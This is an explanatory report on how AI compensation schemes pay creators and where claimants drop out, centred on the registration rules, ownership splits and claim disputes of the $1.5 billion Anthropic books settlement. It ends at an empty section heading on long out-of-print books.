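# Who Is Left Out When AI Compensation Requires Formal Claims

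## How compensation money reaches people, and where they drop out

AI compensation schemes pay people for the use of their writing, music or other data in building AI, mostly in training, when a developer fits a model to a very large body of examples. A developer may copy millions of works without ever dealing with the people who made them. To be paid, people must meet certain conditions, including, in most schemes, filing a formal claim, which is a request for payment with identifying details and evidence.

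The institutions that handle AI compensation money predate AI. Courts use class-action settlements to pay large groups of people, collecting societies gather fees for songwriters and publishers, and mass-tort funds pay people injured by a common cause, such as asbestos. Mass-tort funds have no direct connection with AI, but for decades they have required people to prove harm from a diffuse source.

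### Class-action settlements

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many, and the result binds everyone in the group except those who opt out. In a settlement, the defendant pays on terms that lawyers for the two sides negotiate and a judge must approve. A private company, the settlement administrator, contacts the class, checks the claims and sends the money. The largest AI case so far is the $1.5 billion settlement over books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), JND Legal Administration processes the claims, and a special master, a neutral court-appointed decision-maker, rules on disputes between co-owners of a book. The special master's rulings cannot be appealed.

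Some settlements pay people without requiring claims. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, explains that the administrator can post cheques directly when a defendant has good customer records. More often, the defendant has addresses for only a few customers, or no record of what they bought. Courts then generally approve a "claims-made" process, in which victims have to identify themselves by sending in a form to get anything, instead of the payer identifying them. The FTC has found that requiring claims in its own refund programmes raises administrative costs and lowers participation.

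### Collecting societies

A collecting society licenses many rightsholders' works together. A rightsholder is anyone who legally holds, or shares in, the right that the money is for. Songwriters and radio stations, for example, could not negotiate every licence individually. According to *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights*, an overview from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a society typically monitors the use of works, negotiates tariffs, issues licences, collects fees from users and distributes the money. The society's own rules usually determine who is eligible, within the limits set by law. The European Union's directive on collective management requires, in *Title I General Provisions*, that members own or control the society or that it operate on a not-for-profit basis.

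Whether a collective licence covers rightsholders who haven't joined the society depends on its legal form. A voluntary licence covers only those who signed up. Under extended licensing, once a substantial number of rightsholders have joined, the law extends the society's licence to everyone else in the same category, usually with a right to opt out. Under a mandatory licence, which is created by law, users pay a fee and owners cannot refuse. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue for applying voluntary collective licensing to AI because negotiating each licence separately would often cost more than the licence is worth. Their publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells collective licences, so it has a financial interest in this argument.

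Under a mandatory licence in the United States, streaming and download services pay the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) for the use of songs, and the MLC pays songwriters and publishers. According to *U.S. Register Of Copyrights Continues Designation Of The MLC* (Hollabaugh, 2026), the MLC has nearly 90,000 members and more than 54 million songs in its database, and has paid out nearly $4 billion since 2021. Nobody has to win a lawsuit to receive this money, but registration works much like a claim form because the MLC can't pay for a song that it can't find in its database.

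### Mass-tort funds

A mass tort is a large number of individual injury claims from one cause. The biggest American example is asbestos, and *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the trusts that handle those claims. A bankrupt company transfers assets and its asbestos liabilities to a trust. The company and its creditors, who include people already claiming for asbestos disease, write the eligibility criteria as part of the reorganisation plan, which the courts must confirm. Trustees then run the fund and decide claims, often through an outside processing firm. A committee represents present claimants, and a separate representative acts for people who have yet to come forward. By 2011 there were 60 trusts with about $37 billion between them.

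Most trusts can't pay in full. A trust sets a value for each disease and pays a percentage of it, so a person whose disease is valued at $100,000 receives $44,000 from a trust paying 44 percent. The median trust paid 25 percent. A person can meet every condition for payment and still receive a quarter of the value the trust set for their disease.

### Five conditions

Between being affected and having the money, a person has to get past five conditions.

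1. Coverage: the scheme's rules make the person, or the person's work, eligible.
2. Right: the person holds, or shares in, the right that the money is for.
3. Filing: the person files a claim in time.
4. Proof: the person can show what the scheme requires.
5. Delivery: the payment finds them.

Coverage is usually the condition affected people can do least about. The Anthropic settlement covered only books registered on time with the US Copyright Office, and by the time the lawsuit began it was too late to meet that requirement.

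The right to compensation often belongs to someone other than the creator. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, an author who signed a book over to a publisher in exchange for royalties still counts as an owner. If the author isn't entitled to any payment for the book, they are not an owner and the publisher can claim the whole award.

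People may not need to file at all if the payer has a good enough list of who is eligible. Filing can also be made easier, as in the Anthropic settlement, where an author who does nothing may still receive a share if the publisher files a claim that names them. The proof required varies even more. Most Anthropic claimants could avoid producing a contract by accepting an even split between author and publisher, whereas an asbestos claimant needs medical records and evidence of exposure that may have happened decades earlier. The GAO noted that accurate work records may no longer exist after so long, so a trust may have to rely on other people's depositions or on professional judgment.

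Some people drop out at the delivery stage because cheques go to old addresses or are never cashed. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, which listed the week of November 23, 2026 for the first round of payments, leaves claimants responsible for keeping their payment details current. The MLC has the same problem with unmatched royalties, which are money for uses that nobody has linked to a registered song.

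### The arithmetic

The share of affected people who receive money is the product of the pass rates:

share paid = coverage × right × filing × proof × delivery

Each rate counts only the people who met the previous conditions. The filing rate, for example, is the number of people who file divided by the number who are covered by the scheme and hold the right. Multiplying the rates gives exactly the share of affected people who are paid, because each fraction's numerator is the next one's denominator and the intermediate counts cancel. This is true even if the conditions are not independent, but every rate must refer to the same population and take the conditions in the same order.

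People often confuse coverage with the claims rate. Coverage is the share of affected people or works that a scheme's rules make eligible. The claims rate is the share of eligible people or works for which somebody files a claim. It doesn't measure how many people or works the rules left out, because its denominator includes only eligible ones.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the work of one million writers. The table compares two schemes for paying them, and all its numbers are invented.

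| Condition | Scheme A: pass rate | Writers left | Scheme B: pass rate | Writers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | | 1,000,000 | | 1,000,000 |
| Coverage | 10% | 100,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Right | 50% | 50,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Filing | 90% | 45,000 | 4.5% | 45,000 |
| Proof | 90% | 40,500 | 90% | 40,500 |
| Delivery | 95% | 38,475 | 95% | 38,475 |

Both schemes pay 3.8 percent of the writers, but Scheme A would look far more successful because its reported claims rate would be 90 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for Scheme B.

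The two schemes need different repairs. If every eligible writer in Scheme A filed, the number paid would rise by only 4,275. Doubling its coverage would raise the number by 38,475 if the newly eligible writers passed the later conditions at the same rates as those already eligible. They may well not, since writers shut out by a registration rule may also be harder to find and less likely to have kept their papers. In Scheme B, coverage cannot be increased, and the whole problem is the claim form.

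The same pattern occurs in real settlements. In the Anthropic settlement, rightsholders claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works, but the list held only about an eighth of the distinct works the company had downloaded. Consumer settlements tend to resemble Scheme B. The FTC pooled the cases in its sample that used a claims process and found that claims came to 4 percent of notices sent, administrators approved 86 percent of claims, and recipients cashed 77 percent of cheques. Multiplied together, these rates give between two and three cashed cheques per hundred notices. This figure is approximate because the set of cases differs slightly between rates, and it doesn't measure coverage because it starts from people who received a notice.

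### Rule, contract and burden

People drop out in three ways. Some are excluded by rule, because the terms of the scheme leave them out whatever they do. Some are excluded by contract, because they have already given the right away, typically through an assignment, a contract that transfers it to someone else such as a publisher. Others are excluded by burden, meaning they are entitled to money but don't get it because learning of the scheme, filling in the form, finding the documents or keeping an address up to date was too much for them.

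Exclusion by rule and exclusion by burden overlap. A filing deadline is a rule, but it mainly catches people who struggled with the burden. A registration requirement turns an old burden, one that the author may never have heard of, into a rule. Even so, the legal consequences can differ sharply. According to the notice that the US District Court for the Northern District of California authorised, owners of books missing from the list keep all their rights against Anthropic. Owners of listed books receive no payment and lose the right to sue over the same conduct if neither they nor their co-owners do anything. Exclusion by burden is thus the only kind that takes away a legal claim the person previously had. That claim may have been worth little, since a lawsuit over a single book would often cost more than it could recover.

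Filing burdens are partly meant to prevent fraud. Officials at the asbestos trusts told the GAO that they guard against fraudulent claims to preserve assets for future claimants, and in a fund of fixed size each false claim reduces what others receive. When none of the money can return to the defendant, the shares of people who don't file go to other claimants. None of the Anthropic fund goes back to Anthropic, for example, so when the owners of one book fail to file, the payment for every other book goes up.

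### People, works and dollars

The claims rate depends on whether one counts works or people. *Nearly All Works Claimed in Anthropic Suit* (Hershberger, 2026) reported that 119,876 claims covered the 440,490 claimed works, or nearly four works per claim. A publisher with thousands of titles can raise the rate for works substantially with a single form. The rate for people can't be calculated by dividing those claims by the 594,945 potential class members to whom the administrator sent notices, which gives about 20 percent, because some recipients may have owned nothing on the list and some owners can receive a share through a co-owner's claim.

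The denominator of a claims rate can also be too small. In eight of the FTC's cases, the calculated rate ranged from 219 to 3,263 percent, probably because many people who had never received a direct notice were eligible to file.

Collecting societies tend to report matching as a share of money. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* put unmatched royalties under its licence at about $328.2 million, or 7.8 percent of all the royalty pools it had processed. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) reported that it had matched over 83 percent of that month's pools to registered songs. Neither report's figure gives the share of songs or songwriters matched. If ten writers had one song each, and one song earned $910 while the others earned $10 each, a society that matched only the hit could truthfully report matching 91 percent of the money, even though nine of the ten writers would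 receive nothing.

The share of people left out depends on who counts as affected. Asbestos trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims by the end of 2010, and estimates of the number of Americans exposed range from 27 million to 100 million. Dividing claims by people exposed gives 3 to 12 percent, but one person can claim from several trusts, and many exposed people never fall ill. Counting only those who fell ill would make the denominator far smaller. For AI training, the affected group could likewise be everyone whose work a developer copied or only those who lost income because of it.

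## Registration as a condition: the Anthropic books settlement

The Anthropic settlement's eligibility rules excluded far more books than missed claims did. The case began in August 2024, when the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading millions of books from pirate websites. According to AP (2026), Judge William Alsup found in the summer of 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired the pirated copies. The two sides settled in August 2025. Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

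### What the settlement pays for

The $1.5 billion settlement compensates owners for piracy rather than for training. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on either of the two pirate collections at issue. Class members give up their claims over the downloading and copying of their books before August 25, 2025. They can still sue over text that Claude produces and over anything Anthropic has done since that date. Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books for training, and the settlement pays nothing for this because Judge Alsup had ruled it lawful.

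The novelist Courtney Milan calculated the payment per book, and her figures appear in *Anthropic Settlement Update* on Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals in publishing. The deductions are $101.6 million for lawyers' fees, $2.6 million for their expenses, $18.2 million for an administration reserve, and $45,000 for awards to the three class representatives. That leaves about $1.378 billion for the 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 each, before interest and before authors and publishers divide it. Class counsel had asked for $187.5 million in fees, and Martínez-Olguín added about $195 to the payment for each claimed work by cutting that amount.

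The first payments went out in the week of November 23, 2026, slightly later than the November 15 deadline the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website had forecast in September. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, put them at $2,203.56 per work and relayed a report by The Verge that Milan had received one. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026), on the news page of a company that sells AI writing tools, gives the same amount and week. This instalment is about 70 percent of the total because Anthropic had paid in $1.05 billion by September. The company's stock-market listing on November 19 made the last $450 million due within 30 days. Books whose co-owners disagree about the split will be paid for in a later round.

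### The class definition, clause by clause

The class consists of people and companies that own the right to reproduce certain books. The first condition is that the book was in the version of Library Genesis (LibGen) or Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), both pirate libraries, that Anthropic downloaded. Alsup did not certify a class for Books3, a smaller pirated collection that Anthropic also downloaded.

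The book also needs an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition in the book trade, or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number. Alsup wanted these numbers because the lawyers could take one from a pirate catalogue, look up the book's commercial data and from there find its copyright registration. They could not trace a book this way if it had neither number. Many books published before ISBNs came into use around 1970 lack one, as do many dissertations and pamphlets.

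Next, the owner must have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication. Authors own copyright in a book as soon as they write it. Registration is a separate, optional step in which the owner submits an application, a fee and usually copies of the book. Under section 410 of the US Copyright Act, if the owner registers within five years, a court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate, such as the author's name, are true. A defendant who disputes those facts has to disprove them. If the owner registers later, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate.

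Early registration also makes an owner eligible for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. They normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement or as little as $200 for innocent infringement. Under section 412 of the Act, an owner can get them only by registering before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. The class definition follows this rule, treating Anthropic's download as the infringement. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the cut-off as August 10, 2022.

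The table applies both timing rules to five invented books, each with an ISBN and each in the pirated files.

| Book | Published | Registered | Meets the class rules? | Could its owner seek statutory damages in a separate suit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2015 | June 2015 | Yes | Only by opting out |
| B | March 2010 | May 2018 | No: more than five years after publication | Yes |
| C | July 2022 | September 2022 | Yes: within three months of publication | Only by opting out |
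| D | January 2022 | September 2022 | No: after the download and too late for the three-month rule | No |
| E | May 2019 | Never | No | No |

The owners of books B and D both missed a registration deadline, but the owner of B registered years before the download and can still ask a court for up to $150,000. The owner of D can recover only provable losses from the download, or what Anthropic earned from it.

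Finally, the book must appear on the Works List, the settlement's catalogue of 482,460 titles. A book not on the list is outside the class, even if it meets every other requirement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California added this qualifier at preliminary approval to prevent later disputes over which claims the settlement had ended. Several objectors said that their books belonged on the list. Martínez-Olguín overruled them without deciding whether they were right, reasoning that the settlement does not end claims over omitted books.

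### Why the court insisted on registration

Registration made it possible to bring the case as one lawsuit. A court can certify a class seeking money only if the members' common questions outweigh the individual ones. In a copyright case, each book raises individual questions about whether the copyright is valid, who owns it and how much the owner lost. Trying those questions separately for hundreds of thousands of books would be impractical. Registration can provide a presumption of validity, which settles much of the dispute over validity and ownership, and access to statutory damages, which remove the need to measure each owner's loss. Martínez-Olguín pointed to these two functions when objectors attacked the registration requirement.

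This reasoning is strong for a trial but applies less well to a settlement. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a judge approving a settlement-only class need not ask whether a trial would be manageable, since there will be no trial. The parties could therefore have proposed a wider class when they settled. They would have had to work out what an unregistered book was worth, and Anthropic would have wanted the owners of those books to release their claims in return.

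The financial terms gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a short list. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) describes the $1.5 billion as covering about 500,000 works, with additional payments for works beyond that number. The final list fell 17,540 works short. If the parties had filled the gap and every added work had been claimed, the payment per book would have dropped by about $120, to roughly $3,008. Anthropic, rather than the existing class members, would have paid for any works added after that.

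### Foreign works and the Berne Convention

The registration rule affects foreign books most because most other countries have no equivalent. Article 5 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, provides that the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". An Italian or Brazilian publisher usually has no reason to register a book in Washington, particularly one it has never sold in the United States.

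The United States joined the convention in 1989, more than a century after its adoption, and only partly changed its registration rules. American owners still have to register before they can sue. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering, but section 412 also applies to them, so an unregistered foreign book does not qualify for statutory damages.

Whether this arrangement is compatible with Berne depends on what "exercise" means. Defenders can argue that the treaty protects the right and its ordinary remedies, while statutory damages are an extra that a country may offer on its own terms. Critics can argue that a right is hard to exercise if enforcing it always costs more than it brings in. Their argument is particularly strong for mass copying, where the provable loss per book is tiny and statutory damages make up nearly all of a claim's value. A publisher can't make this argument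 in a US court, because the Copyright Act bars anyone from claiming rights in reliance on Berne. Another government could raise it at the World Trade Organization, whose intellectual-property agreement incorporates this part of the convention.

Martínez-Olguín rejected all requests to expand the class definition or the Works List, including those from eight Italian publishers, among them Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton. She also held that owners outside the class had no standing to object to a settlement that did not bind them, so the people with the most reason to contest the class definition could not do so. Writer Beware reported that one class member, whose objection the judge had rejected, filed a notice of appeal on August 31 that complained about the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. The payments went ahead in November.

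### From seven million copies to 482,460 works

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and the Works List has about 6.9 percent as many entries. Comparing the two numbers overstates how much the rules excluded, because the two pirate libraries overlap and hold many books in several editions and file formats. Some of the copies were also of books whose copyright had expired, so nobody is owed anything for them.

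Distinct works are a better denominator. The list held about an eighth of the distinct works Anthropic downloaded, which implies a total of slightly under four million. The settlement's rules therefore left out around 3.4 million works, about 80 times the 41,970 listed works that nobody claimed.

The number of books each clause excluded is harder to determine because many books fail more than one. A Polish novel with an ISBN but no American registration fails both timing rules, so it is not on the list. A self-published American memoir may have neither an ISBN nor a registration. Dropping any one clause would therefore have admitted fewer books than had failed it.

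### Authors whose publishers did not register

Some authors missed out on settlement payments because their publishers had not registered their books. Registering a book costs less than $100, and publishers commonly handle the paperwork, so many authors would have had no reason to check. One author commented on Writer Beware's post that Anthropic had downloaded both of the author's books with Amazon's publishing arm, which had registered only one. Another wrote in a social media post, reproduced by Writer Beware, that a publisher had registered two of the author's books but not three others. With an even split, the author lost about $4,500 on the three unregistered books, while the publisher stood to collect about $3,000 on the two it had registered. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem was.

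An author in this position may have a claim against the publisher if the contract required it to register the book, but the deadline for suing is a serious obstacle. Under New York law, which governs many American publishing contracts, a party generally has six years from the breach to sue. If a publisher failed to register a novel in 2012, the author's claim would have expired in about 2018, four years before the download made the omission expensive.

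Macmillan voluntarily promised to pay authors affected by missing registrations what they would have received under the settlement, which is about $1,560 per book for an author on an even split. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) quotes what the company told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch about the missing registrations: "this was largely our mistake and we take full responsibility". Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had made such a promise.

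The offer is generous, since Macmillan receives nothing from the settlement for these books and has to fund the payments itself. But Macmillan said it had been telling authors and agents about the commitment when they asked about unregistered books, and an author who never learned of the omission might not ask. The promise also covers only books that missed the settlement because of registration. Someone therefore has to establish that Anthropic downloaded the book and that the book met the other conditions, which the Works List can't show because the book isn't on it.

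### Group registrations and federal employees

Some authors registered their books and still received less than they expected. An author can sometimes register several works with a single application, which costs less than registering them separately. The Works List identifies each work by its copyright registration number, so books that share a number count once. AI Law Wiki describes an objection involving more than 40 books that counted as one work. A payment of $3,127 divided among 40 books comes to about $78 each. With separate registrations, the same books would have brought in about $125,000.

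Using registration numbers helped the administrator. Class counsel explained that they gave each work a unique identifier and produced a definite total, whereas a book can have different ISBNs for its hardback, paperback and electronic editions. This choice disadvantaged authors who had followed the registration rules but had filed their books together. Martínez-Olguín answered that the settlement releases no claims over works not on the list. An author who sued over the remaining books might have to argue that one registration can support several awards of statutory damages.

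The class definition also excludes "personnel of federal agencies". US copyright does not protect work that federal employees write as part of their official duties, so there is nothing to pay for there. But it does protect a novel that a park ranger or tax inspector writes at home. Because the exclusion applies to the person, it leaves out that novelist even if the book was registered on time. Like the other excluded owners, federal employees keep the right to sue.

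### What a preserved claim is worth

The court answered all these objections by saying that owners excluded from the settlement keep their claims. This is legally correct, but the value of those claims varies enormously, depending mainly on when the owner registered the work.

Owners who registered before the download hold claims that can be worth pursuing. These owners include people whose books the list wrongly omitted, people who registered more than five years after publication, and federal employees who registered in time. The opt-outs from the settlement give some indication of what such claims may be worth. Class members filed 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, giving up about $3,127 per work to keep the chance of a larger award. Writer Beware reported that about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out then filed a group of joined lawsuits. These plaintiffs evidently thought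 registered claims were worth more than the settlement paid, although no court has yet tested that judgment.

An owner who never registered is in a much worse position. Suppose an American novelist published a book in 2019 and now wants to sue Anthropic for downloading it. The novelist must first register the book, which is still possible, and then pay a federal court about $400 to file the case. Section 412 bars both statutory damages and an award of legal fees because the registration came after the download. The novelist could recover only actual losses and any profits Anthropic made from the infringement.

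The obvious measure of the loss is the price of the copy Anthropic should have bought, perhaps $15 or $20. The novelist could argue for a licence fee instead, but Alsup's ruling that training was lawful removes the most valuable use such a licence would have covered. Profits would be no easier to recover, because the novelist would have to connect Anthropic's revenue to the pirated copy, and Anthropic's position is that its commercial models never trained on the pirated collections. Filing alone would cost about 20 times the price of the book, and few lawyers would take the case without a prospect of recovering fees.

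The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the US Copyright Office, is a cheaper route than federal court. It can award up to $7,500 in statutory damages for a work that its owner registered too late for section 412, which is more than twice the settlement payment. But a respondent can decline to take part, and the owner must then sue in federal court or drop the claim. Anthropic would have good reason to decline, since a lawsuit would cost the owner more than it could recover.

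Unregistered owners also cannot easily sue as a group. Their losses differ from book to book, and they lack the early registration certificates that allowed Alsup to treat validity and ownership as common questions. Their claims expire three years after they arise, and many US courts count from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. In those courts, an owner who first had reason to know in the summer of 2025, when Alsup's rulings drew wide attention, would have until the summer of 2028 to sue.

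For most of the 3.4 million excluded works, the preserved claim probably has little value in practice. These claims would have been just as weak without a settlement, but their owners missed the chance to share in a case that other people's registrations had made strong.

### Paying unregistered owners less

An earlier copyright settlement included unregistered works but offered less for them. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. Writers and publishers reached a settlement in 2005 that based payments on registration. Owners who had registered in time for statutory damages could receive up to $1,500 per article. Those who had registered too late would receive the greater of $150 or 12.5 percent of the article's original price, and owners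 of unregistered articles would receive the greater of $5 or 10 percent of that price.

The inclusion of unregistered work led to years of litigation. In *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a court could approve a settlement that covered unregistered work. The following year, a federal appeals court rejected the settlement because the owners of unregistered articles needed their own representatives in the negotiations. The settlement capped the total at $18 million, and if claims exceeded the cap, payments for those articles would shrink first. The parties revised the terms, and a judge approved the new settlement in 2014.

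A similar scale could have brought unregistered books into the Anthropic settlement, but the payments would probably have been small. Paying $20 each, roughly the price of a copy, for 3.4 million works would have cost $68 million, or less than 5 percent of the fund. But the administrator expected to spend about $15 million on the 482,460 listed works, or about $31 each. If unregistered books cost as much to handle, finding and paying their owners would have cost more than the owners received. The owners would also have had to give up the right to sue in exchange for the $20.

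## Who holds the right to be paid

The Anthropic settlement pays $3,127 for each claimed book to whoever owns the right to reproduce it. Depending on the contract, that may be the writer, the publisher or both, so a writer can receive nothing even if the book meets every registration rule.

### How writers part with their rights

In US law, copyright in a book usually belongs at first to its writer, who can then transfer it by assignment or by an exclusive licence. An assignment hands over the copyright itself. An exclusive licence leaves the copyright in the writer's name but gives one publisher the sole right to publish the book. The Copyright Act treats both as transfers of ownership. Under either contract, the publisher owns the right to make copies, which is at issue in the Anthropic case.

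The writer of a work made for hire never owns the copyright. The law treats an employer as the author of anything an employee writes as part of the job, so a newspaper owns its staff reporters' articles from the start. A freelancer's work can also count as made for hire if both sides sign an agreement saying so and the work falls into one of nine categories in the Copyright Act. Instructional texts are one of the nine, so a publisher that commissions a textbook can be its legal author.

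Rights can also return to the writer. Many publishing contracts have a reversion clause that applies when a book goes out of print, and the Copyright Act separately lets authors cancel most transfers after about 35 years, though not for works made for hire. Writer Beware's *Reversion Redux* explains why writers often never regain the rights to their out-of-print books. The author usually has to request reversion, and the publisher then has a set period to reprint the book. Many contracts don't meaningfully define "out of print", and a publisher with an ebook edition may never have to declare the book out of print.

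People who post on websites usually keep their copyright. The terms of service give the platform a broad, non-exclusive licence, which typically lets it pass the posts on to other companies. Users could also license the same posts to an AI developer, but developers have little reason to negotiate with millions of people when the platform can supply all the posts.

### Legal and beneficial owners

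The settlement pays both legal and beneficial owners. The notice authorised by the US District Court for the Northern District of California defines a legal owner as whoever holds the exclusive right to publish and reproduce the book, and a beneficial owner as someone who transferred that right in exchange for royalties. According to the University of California Press's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*, the press is the legal owner and almost all of its authors are beneficial owners. The Copyright Act lets both kinds of owner sue, since piracy can cost authors royalties and publishers sales.

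Suppose two historians each assign a book to the same publisher. One takes $5,000 and a 10 percent royalty, and the other takes a flat $20,000. The first is a beneficial owner and can normally claim half of the $3,127 settlement payment. The second has no claim, so the publisher can take the full amount. The historian who took the flat fee may still have earned more overall if the book sold badly.

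The class excludes companies that own only the right to adapt a book, so a studio that bought only the film rights gets no share. Agents don't qualify either, because they don't own rights in the books they sell.

### The default split

The court-approved *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025) sets out how owners divide each payment. For trade and university press books, half goes to the author and half to the publisher unless one of them claims a different share and submits evidence for it. Co-authors divide the author's half equally. If a university press book has three authors, the press receives about $1,564 and each author about $521.

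The split resembles the terms of many publishing contracts, which divide money recovered from copyright infringers equally. According to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025), the class's lawyers made the split optional because they could not have reviewed every contract. Five author groups, including the Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, supported the optional split in a joint declaration. They valued having a standard split that reflected most trade and university press contracts, according to *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), published by Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms representing the class.

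The table shows what the author of one novel would receive under three contracts, before interest.

| Contract | Owner when Anthropic downloaded the novel | Author receives | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published | Author | $3,127 | Nothing |
| Trade contract in force, both sides accept the default | Author and publisher | $1,563.50 | $1,563.50 |
| Trade contract, rights reverted in 2019 | Author | $3,127 | Nothing |

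A self-published author keeps the whole payment even if Amazon sold the book, because Amazon is only a distributor and owns no publishing rights.

The date of reversion also matters. Davis (2026), in *Anthropic settlement notices*, warned members of Britain's Society of Authors that the rights must have returned to the author before August 10, 2022, the settlement's cut-off for Anthropic's downloads. If the novel's rights had reverted in 2023, the publisher could have a valid claim to half, because it owned the right when Anthropic copied the book. A publisher that took two years to answer a 2021 reversion request could therefore gain $1,563.50 from its own delay. Writer Beware suggests that authors who made a proper request and never got an answer may still qualify for the full amount, and advises them to ask the settlement administrator.

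An equal split can also differ from what the contract provides. Writer Beware describes a lawsuit by Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, an author who opted out of the settlement and sued Anthropic separately. Under Gilbert's contract with the publisher Wiley, if Wiley pursues an infringer, it recovers its expenses and splits the rest equally with him. If Wiley does not act after Gilbert asks it to, he can sue at his own expense and keep everything. Gilbert says that Wiley did not respond within the 30 days he gave it. Wiley later filed a claim in the settlement, but the claim had no effect because Gilbert had already opted out. He is asking the court to rule that Wiley has no right to any of the money.

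Under clauses like this one, the publisher earns its half by bringing the case. Three authors brought the Anthropic case, and according to Writer Beware, publishers showed little interest in it at first. An author with Gilbert's contract could have argued for the whole payment on that basis. The publisher could have replied that joining the class and filing a claim counted as pursuing the infringer. With the default, authors and publishers don't have to argue about this for every book.

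### Textbooks

Books from educational publishers have no default split. According to the court's notice, contracts for these books vary so much that a default could confuse authors and publishers. Each claimant instead states in good faith what percentage the contract gives them, and has to submit documents only if the other side disagrees.

Many textbook authors were unhappy with the share of the payment their publishers claimed. Albanese (2026), in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*, reported on a letter from Kim Pawlak, executive director of the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which represents about 4,000 authors. Pawlak wrote that publishers in many cases were claiming 85 to 95 percent, sometimes for out-of-print books whose authors may have been owed the full amount. Writer Beware heard from authors whose publishers, Wiley and Pearson, claimed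 75 to 90 percent.

These claims may be right. Textbook royalties are often between 10 and 15 percent, so a publisher claiming 85 to 90 percent may be dividing the payment as if it were income from sales. But many contracts also give authors a larger share, often half, when the publisher licenses the work to someone else. If a contract doesn't mention infringement, the two sides have to argue over which clause is the better comparison. An author on a 10 percent royalty would get $313 under the sales clause and about $1,564 under a licensing clause that gives authors half. The court's notice gives no rule for such contracts and tells authors to file anyway and ask the administrator.

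The $1,251 difference on one title is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. At $300 an hour, it would pay for about four hours' work, and Pawlak described contracts of more than 20 pages that do not mention AI training or class settlements. But a publisher with 5,000 textbooks in the settlement would gain about $6.3 million by taking 90 percent instead of 50, so it can afford to have lawyers prepare one argument and use it for every title.

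Pawlak's association has an interest in the outcome, and PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) reported that about three dozen claimants had asked it for help. That is too few to show how common such claims are, but the total at stake could be large. *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025), from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that advises authors on copyright, predicted that many eligible books would be scholarly works and textbooks from the largest academic publishers. Pawlak estimated that educational authors made up about a quarter of the class. If a quarter of the claimed books were educational, each ten-percentage-point change in the average split would move about $34 million between authors and publishers.

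### Allocation disputes

In September 2026 the administrator began sending claimants a summary of who else had claimed each book and what share they wanted. Co-owners who disagreed had 30 days, later extended to 60, to settle it themselves. If they can't, the administrator tries to help them agree, and the special master, Theodore K. Cheng, decides what they still can't resolve. Money for a disputed book stays in an interest-bearing account until the dispute is settled. Two objectors had argued that the process was inadequate because it left out authors' agents and that Cheng would favour publishers. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected both arguments, noting that she had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts of interest.

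Many of the disagreements came from mistakes. Writer Beware collected reports of more than 20 publishers and imprints claiming a share of the payment for books whose rights had reverted, and of more than 20 claiming the whole payment for books still in print. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form, and HarperCollins corrected its claims on reverted books. Several publishers told the administrator they had meant to choose the default, and it began changing their claims. Some authors also found literary agencies listed as claiming 15 to 25 percent, but several agencies denied having filed any claim. One agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's details from the contract's payment clause.

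An error is much harder for an author to correct than for a publisher to make. One mistake on a bulk form can affect hundreds of books, and each author then has to notice it and respond. Writer Beware's blogger found unexpected claims on a page headed "No Disagreements". Pawlak wrote that many authors had missed the administrator's first email, and that some had neither a copy of their contract nor a contact at their publisher. Authors who did not file their own claim in time cannot challenge the split, even if they qualify for a payment because their publisher named them.

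Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, described seven books that the administrator's website listed as disputed even though the author and publisher had told the administrator they agreed. Powers got an explanation only after writing to the administrator and raising the possibility of going to court. Forgotten Books, a company Powers did not recognise as the publisher, had also claimed another of the author's books.

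### Long out-of-print books

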